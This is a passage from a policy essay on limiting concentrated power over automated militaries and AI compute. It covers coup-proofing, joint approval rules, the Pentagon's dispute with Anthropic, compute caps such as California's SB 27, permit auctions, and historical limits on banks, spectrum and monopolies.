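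Other researchers disagree about how well counterbalancing works. *Rethinking Coup Risk* calls the evidence "quite mixed" and cites two studies that link it to a lower risk of coups and two that do not. One of the favourable studies, Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), finds counterbalancing effective in a worldwide sample from 1961 to 2000. (This is not the Powell who modelled bargaining over territory.) Powell expected it to work by making plots hard to coordinate. If he is right, the method would suit automated forces better, because ten human commanders would still have to conspire with one another.

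None of this research deals with a coup plotted by the head of state. De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups, in countries where the norm against coups is weaker than in the United States. The forces it studies often answer directly to the ruler, so they protect him from his generals and would be the natural choice if he wanted to shut down parliament. A country can guard against a coup by its president only if some forces answer to someone else. American governors command their states' National Guard units, for example, though the president can call those units into federal service.

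### Weaker defence and the risk of civil war

Armies value unity of command because divided armies fight badly, and there is good evidence that fear of coups makes armies worse. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* compares North with South Vietnam between 1963 and 1975, and Iran with Iraq between 1980 and 1988. Authoritarian rulers who faced a serious threat of a coup tended to run their armies in ways that wasted their strength, while those who faced no such threat and had ambitions abroad tended to adopt the effective practices associated with democracies. *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force* (Jonathan Powell, 2014) adds that counterbalancing takes resources away from the regular army.

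Much of the damage, though, comes from habits that Forethought's rules don't require. Rulers afraid of their officers typically promote them for loyalty, restrict their training and keep decisions at the top. Putting many officers in charge of small groups of robots spreads decisions out instead. The damage can also be reversed. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) shows that Iraq's army, the usual example of a force ruined by its ruler's suspicions, fought much better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein changed his mind about which threats he faced.

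Joint approval has a more direct drawback, since an army under attack can't wait for a committee. How serious this is depends on the approval rule. Suppose each official can be reached 90 per cent of the time, always approves a lawful order, and has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unlawful one, independently of the others.

| Approval needed | Chance that a lawful order goes through | Chance that enough officials would approve an unlawful order |
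|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Three out of three | 73% | 0.8% |
| Three out of five | 99% | 5.8% |

On these invented numbers, requiring approval from three out of five officials is more reliable than requiring it from one, and much harder to abuse. This calculation assumes that the officials decide independently. If a president appoints five loyalists who always vote together, the chance of approving an unlawful order returns to 20 per cent. Approvals also take time even when everyone is reachable, so an army would probably need standing permission to shoot down incoming missiles, and could require votes only for operations at home or changes of objective.

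An army that uses several suppliers has to accept some robots that are worse than the best. The loss is small while the leading developers are a few months apart, but would grow if one pulled far ahead. In return, the army would be less exposed to foreign attack. If one model runs seven out of ten military commands, an enemy who finds a single flaw in it could disable 70 per cent of the force.

The objection that counterweights raise the risk of civil war is harder to answer. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to where an armed counterweight exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and another attempt in 1965 that turned into a civil war. Jonathan Powell's *Trading coups for civil war* (2014), a study of African leaders, found that states with more counterweights had a significantly higher risk of civil conflict.

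Some risk of fighting is unavoidable, because a coup fails when somebody is able and willing to fight it. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad the coup would be. Most past coups left rulers whom others could later overthrow, so a country might reasonably prefer a bloodless coup to a war. Forethought fears that rulers with a loyal AI workforce could stay in power indefinitely, and anyone who finds that convincing should accept a higher risk of fighting to prevent a coup.

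The studies also concern rival forces with their own leaders and interests. Requiring joint approval inside one army doesn't create a second army, so it should cause less resentment and leave fewer people equipped to fight a civil war. That is a guess, because no country has had a mostly automated army to test it on. Governments would have an advantage if they adopted the rule before the robots exist, because it would not take away control that a commander already has.

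### One command for drones, and a dispute with a supplier

The United States is instead bringing its drone programmes together. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). These commands direct forces from several services, either in one region or for one purpose. The new one is to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command.

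Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a Pentagon memo of 30 November, a single headquarters led by a four-star officer should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation passes. That covers only powers the secretary already has, though it would let much of the work go ahead without a vote.

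The Pentagon has a reasonable case for the new headquarters, because scattered programmes have slowed the adoption of cheap drones and the approved mission is largely to work with industry to build and sustain them quickly. It is not yet clear how far the new commander will also direct drones in battle. If the commander directs most of them, that officer will control a modest share of all American military force but a very large share of the part that has no soldiers to refuse an order. The modest share would grow as drones replaced soldiers, even if no rule changed. The Pentagon could avoid this by letting the new headquarters set standards and buy from several suppliers, while leaving the other eleven commands in control of the drones they use.

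The Pentagon and Anthropic are in a legal dispute about how much influence a supplier may keep over the military's use of its products. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

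The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The worry about coups supports both sides. An unelected company that can alter or withdraw the model running an army's weapons has a kind of veto over that army. But Forethought recommends that contracts restrict how governments use AI, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's response exposes a weakness in that plan, since a government that dislikes the terms can shut out the supplier and look for one with looser terms.

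Excluding a supplier also makes the army more dependent on those that remain. If three developers can supply models good enough for its weapons, the army can avoid getting more than a third of its models from any one of them. If it excludes one developer, it must get at least half from one of the other two.

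## Ceilings on computing power

An army can spread its contracts among several suppliers only if several developers have enough compute to build good models. Some proposals would cap the compute an actor may own. Others would cap what a country may import, what a developer may use for research, or how many chips may run in total. Most people who propose these caps want to slow AI down or keep chips from a rival. The caps would therefore often affect an actor's share of compute only as a by-product, and sometimes in the opposite way from a limit on that share.

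### Quotas and thresholds

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes two simple quotas. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the AI chips that an actor may own and use. Barnett's example is 5,000 trillion operations a second, which allows five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. A cap on operations limits how much calculation an actor may do in a given period, such as 10^21 operations a month. The second example is much stricter, because five H100s running at full speed for 30 days would perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, 13 times the monthly limit.

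An actor that reached the hardware cap could not acquire more chips. One that used up its operations would have to stop until the next month, or until auditors confirmed that it had done no forbidden work. A regulator could enforce the hardware cap with a central register of chips and a way to verify each chip's location. Cloud providers could enforce the cap on operations by rationing computing time, or the chips could count their own operations. An actor could get round either cap by setting up several companies that each claimed a full quota, unless the rule treated affiliates as a single actor. An actor at the hardware cap could also get more computing from the same chips by running them for longer.

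Quotas this small would close every commercial AI company. A quota large enough for such a company to operate would soon be out of date, because the world's stock of chips is growing fast. Regulators would have to keep raising the quota or accept a much tighter limit than they had chosen.

A threshold can also trigger closer supervision instead of a ban. In September 2026 Greg Jensen, of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, called for bank-style oversight of companies with more than 5 per cent of American or global AI compute. Companies above that level could still keep their chips and buy more.

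By Epoch AI's estimates, four developers each used more than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute in December 2025, and SpaceXAI used just under 5 per cent. If 70 per cent of the world's AI compute is American, the American threshold of 5 per cent of the national total equals only 3.5 per cent of the world's, so SpaceXAI would probably have crossed it. But a test based on ownership instead of use would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips.

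A low threshold gives supervisors plenty of warning. If a company has 5 per cent of the total and its holdings double every year relative to everyone else's, it needs more than three years to reach a third and more than four to reach half. Companies also have less reason to hide chips from a regulator who will only carry out examinations than from one who will take the chips away. But a company could pass every examination and still end up with 60 per cent. Supervisors could see a decisive advantage coming, but could not prevent it without a further power to stop purchases or order sales.

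### Limits by country

The most detailed attempt to ration chips by quota was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, in its last week in office. It used export licences to limit how many American AI chips each country could buy.

| Destination | Chips it could import from 2025 to 2027 |
|---|---|
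| 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan | No quota |
| About 120 other countries, such as India and Poland | About 50,000 H100-equivalents each, or twice that under an agreement with Washington |
| China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | Almost none |

Companies that met strict security standards could build data centres abroad outside these quotas, but the rule still limited where they put their compute. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and the allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group.

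Under these percentages, a company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 70,000 in India. Five such companies could have placed 350,000 there, seven times India's own quota. The percentages restricted only where chips were located, so a company could grow without limit if it built enough at home. Once it reached the limit in a country, it had to add 93 chips elsewhere for every seven it added there.

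A buyer whose country had used up its quota would not get a licence, but there were ways round this. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year per buyer did not count towards the quota, so a hundred separate buyers could have imported about 170,000 outside it. A company in a country with a quota could also have rented chips in an allied country, because the quota covered only chips shipped into its own country. Smugglers could have brought in chips without a licence.

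The rule restricted countries with less computing power than the United States but not the United States itself, so it could increase the strongest actor's share rather than limit it. Suppose the United States has 70 of the world's 100 units of compute. If every country triples its holdings, the American share stays at 70 per cent. If the United States triples its holdings but a quota allows the other countries only to double theirs, the American share rises to 78 per cent. That result was consistent with the rule's purpose, which was to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries.

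On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Because companies never had to comply, there is no evidence on how well the quotas would have worked. The episode shows that a ceiling is fragile when one government writes it alone and can drop it after an election.

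Since then the department has set volumes case by case. In November 2025 it authorised G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. In January 2026 it made it possible to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, on conditions that included a ceiling of half the volume sold to American customers. This is a ratio limit of 2:1, which keeps China to a third of the two countries' combined purchases of such chips. Unlike a quota of 50,000, the ceiling rises whenever American customers buy more.

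Limits on chips also push developers to get more out of the ones they have. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that American export rules gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to do this. They cite DeepSeek, which performed about as well as frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Its design activates only part of the model at a time and compresses what the model keeps in memory. DeepSeek might have found these methods anyway, since every developer wants lower costs. But if the export rules did help, they made Chinese developers more competitive in methods even as they widened the gap in chips.

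### Limits on research use

A limit on use restricts what an actor may do with its chips without capping how many it holds. The most prominent example is a California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main mechanisms, which would start on 1 April 2027. One would cap the percentage of a developer's compute that may go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The other is a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed. For some time after last changing a new model, a developer could test it and sell access to it, but could not use it to help build the next one. The bill does not yet give the percentage or the length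 of the wait.

Both mechanisms apply only to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $1 billion pays for about 57,000 of them for a year, with nothing left for salaries. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in about a month. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

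The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the two limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also slow AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. If a developer broke the rules, the attorney general could ask a court to order it to stop and to fine it up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation on each day. The bill leaves that percentage open too.

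Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap on research that improves capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

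A rough calculation gives a similar delay. In Dean and Larsen's example, a developer now spends 64 per cent of its compute on such research, so a cap of 15 per cent cuts its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the developer's total compute grows 2.6 times a year, as the world's stock has, its research compute returns to the old level after about 18 months. It then grows at the old rate, so it stays about 18 months behind where it would have been without the cap. The delay to AI progress should be shorter, because people can still think of new ideas and use the remaining compute more carefully.

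### Why a research cap leaves total power alone

Suppose a leading developer has a million H100-equivalents and a smaller rival has 200,000. Under a 15 per cent cap, the leader may use 150,000 for research and the rival 30,000. Both slow down, but the leader still has five times as much research compute as the rival. It can also serve more customers with the 490,000 chips that the cap has taken from research, so it may gain revenue and market share.

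A percentage cap gives the leader a reason to buy more chips, since every 100 it adds let it use another 15 for research. If it had five million chips, it could legally use 750,000 for research, more than the 640,000 it used before the cap.

The rival gains on the leader only if the cap doesn't apply to it. If the rival is in another country and still devotes 64 per cent of its compute to research, it has 128,000 chips on research against the leader's 150,000. This would reduce the leader's advantage in new models, but not its advantage in running existing ones.

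In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap and, as a backstop, a limit on the size of any single training run. Under an absolute cap of, for example, 150,000 H100-equivalents, the leader could not raise its limit by buying more chips, and the rival could grow until it matched the leader's research compute. The companies using the most research compute would pay the most tax, even before they reached the cap. The leader could still own as many chips as it liked for other purposes.

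AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes minimums instead of a maximum. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Raising the customer minimum to 100 per cent would amount to a pause. To discourage companies from passing off other research as safety work, they would be required to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve its models would therefore have to share that work with its competitors.

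The timing of the delay matters as well as its length. Under a fixed percentage, most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak. Lifland and colleagues at AI Futures Project would prefer it to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. A waiting period slows the later stages more, because companies then depend most on their newest models to do the research. They therefore like SB 27, which combines a fixed percentage with a waiting period.

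### How developers could get round a research cap

Of the weaknesses in SB 27, Lifland and colleagues worry most about its exemption for models trained with no more than 10^25 operations. Methods improve so fast that a new model below this level can probably beat a larger one that is several months old. A developer could therefore use new small models for research instead of waiting to use its best one. If it could also do enough of its research on small models, it might escape the cap on research compute, or even stay below the spending threshold at which the bill applies.

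The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its operations, so a developer with several types of chip could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. Independent verification of the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator could not conduct audits itself.

Startups could use a large developer's newest model for research without waiting, and the work would not count towards the developer's cap. The results might then reach the developer. AI Futures Project describes a similar problem with its own minimums, where a company could sell computing time to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, and then buy the data back. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on their customers' conversations.

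Reactions to the bill were mostly favourable among people who worry about AI risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it but would not have a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz also reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon has mixed feelings because of concerns about caps on a fraction of compute. One good reason for concern is the incentive to buy more chips.

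Congress might override the bill before it has much effect. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would set aside state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December. Lifland and colleagues fear that even starting in April 2027 could be too late. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers is May 2027, and the other forecasters expect it later that year.

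### Plan A's permits for chips and robots

Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would limit total compute and let companies trade the right to use it. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Kokotajlo and three colleagues published it in July 2026 as a scenario of what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, and countries delay its development until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each side accepts that the other could destroy its data centres if the deal broke down.

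Even without superintelligence, AI in this scenario is good enough to run factories and build more robots and chips, so the economy could grow fast enough to frighten both sides. The countries in the deal respond with cap-and-trade, issuing a fixed total of permits that holders may buy and sell. According to details quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the countries confine industry that relies on AI to special economic zones, monitor it there much as they monitor data centres, and let the production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year.

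In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox instead give the limit as one doubling a year. After five years, that would multiply the starting amount by 32, while fourfold annual growth would multiply it by 1,024.

In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The compute cap is 250 times what manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and compute would have to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5 a year to reach it. The cap would therefore let compute grow about as fast as it has recently, but prevent the much faster growth that might follow once robots build the factories.

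Companies in the scenario want more robots than the cap allows, and each robot permit costs about $200,000. At that price, 80 million permits would sell for $16 trillion. Governments auction the permits and use the proceeds for a citizens' dividend, according to Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The LessWrong reviewer thinks $200,000 is too low, given the plan's other assumptions, and expects the cap to slow economic growth significantly.

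The reviewer also expects the permits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious division for the countries to settle on. Equal growth rates would lock in the present ratios, so the weaker countries would want faster growth, and the stronger ones would have little reason to agree to it.

An actor could get round the permits by using consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* suggests that if fast economic growth increased production of consumer hardware twofold or tenfold, one actor might be able to collect the equivalent of 5 to 10 per cent of all 2026 consumer hardware without anyone noticing. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would require permits for consumer chips too, or have them redesigned so that nobody could use them to train AI.

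### Allowances that reward efficiency

In a January 2026 paper, Bornstein and Bedi propose a system with a more modest purpose. They want to reduce the energy AI uses and help academics and small companies compete with large ones. Like Plan A, their proposal borrows from markets in pollution permits, in which each company needs enough allowances to cover what it emits and can sell any left over.

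Many emissions markets give out most allowances free, so that companies don't move to places with looser rules. One method, grandfathering, gives each company allowances for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. Applied to compute, this would protect whoever was already largest. A company that used 60 per cent of the compute in the base year would receive 60 per cent of the free allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi prefer to describe benchmarking, the other common method, as a reward for efficiency. A company's allowance is its output multiplied by a benchmark amount of pollution or energy per unit and by an adjustment factor for that company. According to Papernotes' *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a summary of the paper, the AI version counts only the operations that companies use to run models, sets the benchmark in energy per operation, and lets companies save allowances for later. Bornstein and Bedi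 prove that, in their model, the system reduces how much computation a company chooses to do.

Suppose the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy for each unit of compute. A large company runs 600 units of compute and needs 0.8 units of energy for each. It receives an allowance of 540, uses 480 and can sell 60. A small company runs 100 units and needs 1.2 units of energy for each, so it receives 90, uses 120 and has to buy 30. In this example, the system transfers money from the small company to the large one.

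Bornstein and Bedi expect small companies to profit from being more efficient, but large ones can often afford newer chips and better engineers. They note that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Under this method, a company that doubles its output also gets twice as many free allowances, so the benchmark controls how efficiently a company works much more than how large it becomes.

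### An auction of 100 permits

A fixed total does not determine who holds the permits. Suppose a government auctions 100 permits to five companies, and each permit allows one unit of compute. The highest bids win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each permit.

| Company | Most it would pay per permit | Permits it wants | Permits it gets with no holding limit | Permits it gets with a 25% limit |
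|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| B | $8 million | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| C | $6 million | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| D | $5 million | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| E | $4 million | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Without a holding limit, company A gets 60 per cent of the permits, even though the total stays within the cap. It pays the most because it can earn the most from each unit of compute, perhaps through a better model or more customers.

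Giving the permits away equally would not change this if the companies could trade. Each would start with 20 permits. D and E would sell all of theirs to A, which values them more, and C would sell 10 to B. A would again end up with 60, B with 30 and C with 10. The equal start would make D and E richer but leave them with no compute.

A might even buy permits it had no use for. B and C value their remaining 40 permits at $300 million, so A would have to pay at least that much for them. It would do so if having no competitors were worth more to it than that.

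With a 25 per cent limit, four companies get 25 permits each, so no two together hold more than half. The limit lowers the winners' combined value for their permits from $900 million to $725 million, because A would have made better use of the permits that go to C and D. It also lowers the price per permit from $6 million to $4 million, so the government collects $400 million instead of $600 million.

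The limit has to cover later trades and leases as well as the auction, or A could buy the others' permits the next day. It also has to count permits that friendly companies hold on A's behalf. The auction needs at least four serious bidders, since three companies could buy only 75 permits and the other 25 would go unused. Governments that auction radio spectrum sometimes impose this kind of limit. For chips, a permit register would also give regulators an up-to-date record of every actor's share.

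### Inventions that needed few chips

A ceiling on chips restrains AI more if it also slows the discovery of better methods. In July 2025, Barnett tried to estimate how much it would do so by studying 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the original papers to estimate how many operations the researchers' experiments took and the combined speed of their chips, then checked which innovations would have stayed within various caps.

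About half of these innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

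The two types of cap would have stopped different work. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s but very little calculation. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that they ran well.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. But the typical innovation needs more compute over time. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

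The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often later tests of whether a method still works in a large model, so an innovation may take much more computing power than estimated. But researchers with fewer chips would plan their experiments more carefully and look for ideas that need less computing power to test. The study also counts every innovation equally, although the half that a cap would have prevented may have been more or less important than the other half.

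*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by contrast, suggests that slower compute growth would slow AI progress. It models the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In this model, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, partly because better methods also depend on compute. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that doubles every four months would double every eight.

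As a check, the study compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models trained with more compute could complete longer tasks, and the relationship was similar in both families. This supports the link between compute and ability, but it is weaker evidence that researchers with fewer chips discover fewer methods, because models within a family are built with largely the same methods.

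The two studies are compatible if developers can find many ideas with a few chips but need many more chips to turn those ideas into a powerful model. Caps of eight or even 1,000 H100s are far below any plausible share limit. A company with a quarter of the world's chips would have ample compute for any experiment in Barnett's list, so a share limit would barely slow its research. Once the company reached the limit, better methods would be its main way to keep growing stronger.

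## Ceilings on companies, banks and landholdings, and their costs

A share limit on compute would apply mostly to private companies. Economists usually object that such limits waste money, discourage investment and send business abroad. Governments have capped private holdings of bank deposits, radio spectrum and land, broken up one monopoly and opened another's patents. These cases provide some evidence of how large the costs are.

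### Two 10 per cent limits on American banks

In 1994 Congress let banks merge across state lines with few restrictions. To reassure people who feared that a few giants would take over, it also capped the share of national deposits a bank could reach through such mergers. Regulators generally may not let a bank buy one from another state if the buyer would then control more than 10 per cent of the deposits in the country's insured banks (Federal Register, 2014). A second cap, of 30 per cent, applied within each state, but states could change it. More than 15 later abolished theirs, often at the request of bank lobbyists, according to the advocacy group ILSR.

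No bank was near the 10 per cent cap in 1994. Mergers then brought three banks up to it, according to *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011) by FSOC, the council of American regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. Bank of America exceeded the cap by buying institutions that the law did not cover.

The deposit cap also gave large banks a reason to take more risk. A bank that wanted to make another acquisition could replace some of its deposits with other kinds of borrowing, which lowered its share of deposits without shrinking the bank. But those lenders are more likely than insured savers to withdraw their money in a crisis.

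In 2010 Congress added a second limit that avoids this problem. A financial company may not buy another company if its liabilities would then exceed 10 per cent of the liabilities of all financial companies. For most American companies, the law calculates liabilities as the value of loans and other commitments, weighted by risk, minus capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A bank with $2.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets and $250 billion of capital therefore has liabilities of $2.25 trillion under this rule. It can lower that figure by raising more capital or dropping risky loans, either of which makes it less likely to fail. The total for all companies is $23.85 trillion from July 2026 to June 2027, according to a copy of the official notice on Govly, so the limit is about $2.38 trillion.

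Both limits have an exception for rescues. JPMorgan Chase used it in May 2023 to buy First Republic, a failed bank with $92 billion of deposits (Tully 2023, *JPMorgan clears the First Republic wreckage*). The exception gives the government more potential buyers for a failed bank, but it also lets the largest banks grow through acquisitions during a crisis, when their rivals are weakest. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant AI companies absorb their rivals in the same way.

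Except in rescues, the deposit cap stopped the three largest banks from buying rival lenders for about a decade. The banks still grew, because neither limit applies when a bank grows by attracting customers itself. JPMorgan's deposits rose by 132 per cent between 2014 and 2022, partly because pandemic aid added to its customers' balances.

FSOC predicted in 2011 that the largest banks would not get far above 10 per cent through internal growth. Whether it was right depends on which estimate is used. Tully puts JPMorgan at 16.1 per cent of deposits at the end of 2022, while Risk.net's *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits* puts it at 11.2 per cent a few months later. The lower figure is probably better, because it compares deposits at the bank's American branches with a national total of $17.45 trillion. Even the $2.2 trillion in deposits that Tully gives for JPMorgan would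 be less than 13 per cent of that total.

The limits probably reduce efficiency only slightly. Most of the pre-2000 studies that FSOC reviewed found that banks stop getting cheaper to run, relative to their size, somewhere between $100 million and $25 billion in assets, far below the size at which either limit matters. Some newer studies found that size still brought savings even at the largest banks, though these were often modest. FSOC's conclusions about the second limit were forecasts, because the law was only a few months old.

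The second limit is also looser for foreign banks. It counts the worldwide liabilities of an American company but only the American liabilities of a foreign one. Suppose an American bank has liabilities of $2 trillion, all at home, and a foreign bank has $1.5 trillion, of which $0.1 trillion are in the United States. The American bank can't buy the foreign one, because together they would have $3.5 trillion. The foreign bank can buy the American one, because only $2.1 trillion would count.

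A limit only on buying other companies would be much weaker for AI than for banks. AI companies get most of their compute by ordering new chips and building or renting data centres, and they rarely need to buy a competitor. A rule copied from banking would not have stopped Google from coming to hold a quarter of the world's AI chips. Preventing that would require a limit on all growth, which makes the objection about incentives much stronger.

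### A quarter of the airwaves

The American spectrum cap did cover growth of every kind. Mobile phone companies need licences to use radio frequencies. Until November 2001, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let no company hold more than 45 megahertz of mobile spectrum in any one area, or 55 in rural areas (FCC, 2001). About 180 megahertz were available in each area, so the usual limit was a quarter, and at least four companies had to share the market. Because the total was fixed, the cap limited both the amount of spectrum a company could hold and its share of the total.

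On 8 November 2001 the FCC raised the cap to 55 megahertz everywhere and decided to abolish it from January 2003. After that, the agency would judge each deal separately. The higher cap alone would have let three companies hold 165 of the 180 megahertz.

Large carriers had complained of running short of capacity in crowded cities. Nancy Victory, writing for the Bush administration, wanted the cap repealed immediately because competition was vigorous and the government had other ways to stop harmful mergers. Michael Copps, the only commissioner to vote against repeal, answered that companies had reached the cap in almost no markets and that the FCC could grant waivers where spectrum was scarce. In *Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, Copps (2001) said that for some companies repeal was "more about corporate mergers than it is about anything else". But Nobel (2001) reported in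 *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* that three large carriers were close to the limit in several markets. The cap probably hampered carriers in a few cities and had almost no effect elsewhere, which supports the waivers Copps wanted more than full repeal.

Mergers soon followed. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, and Verizon agreed to buy Alltel in 2008. Computerworld's *Wireless prices lower despite industry consolidation, GAO finds* puts AT&T and Verizon's combined share of subscribers at 51.5 per cent in 2006 and 61.7 per cent in 2009. By 2010 four companies served more than 90 per cent of subscribers, though none had more than a third, according to *Enhanced Data Collection Could Help FCC Better Monitor Competition* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Small carriers were finding it harder to get the latest phones and pay for their networks,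 but wireless prices were about half what they had been in 1999.

Better technology would have made calls cheaper even without repeal, so the fall in prices doesn't show that repeal was harmless. A comparison between countries is more informative. *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2018) covers prices and investment in 33 countries from 2002 to 2014. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the paper estimates that a merger that turned four equal companies into three would raise customers' bills by an average of 16.3 per cent and each company's investment by 19.3 per cent.

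Both sides of the argument can use these figures. Larger companies do invest more, as opponents of limits say, but three companies that each invest 19.3 per cent more still invest about a tenth less in total than the original four. That total is only an indication, because the study found no conclusive effect on total investment, while the effect on prices is much clearer.

### Breaking up Standard Oil and opening Bell's patents

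Governments can also act after a company has become dominant. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Standard had refined about 90 per cent of American oil at its height, but new competitors had already cut its share to about two thirds. The order gave Standard's shareholders a proportional stake in each new company, so John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard, now owned about a quarter of each of the 34. A regulator who counted by ownership would therefore have seen much less change than one who counted companies. For some years, most of the new companies also kept to their own territories.

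In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. The settlement, a 1956 consent decree, left Bell whole but required it to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. According to Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, the decree opened more than 7,800 patents. The semiconductor industry grew from early work on transistors at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm.

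*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the decree led to more invention. New patents cite the older ones they build on, so citations give a rough count of later inventions. Comparing citations before and after 1956 would be misleading because Bell's fields might have grown anyway, so the researchers compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents that belonged to others. Growth across the whole field should have raised citations to both groups.

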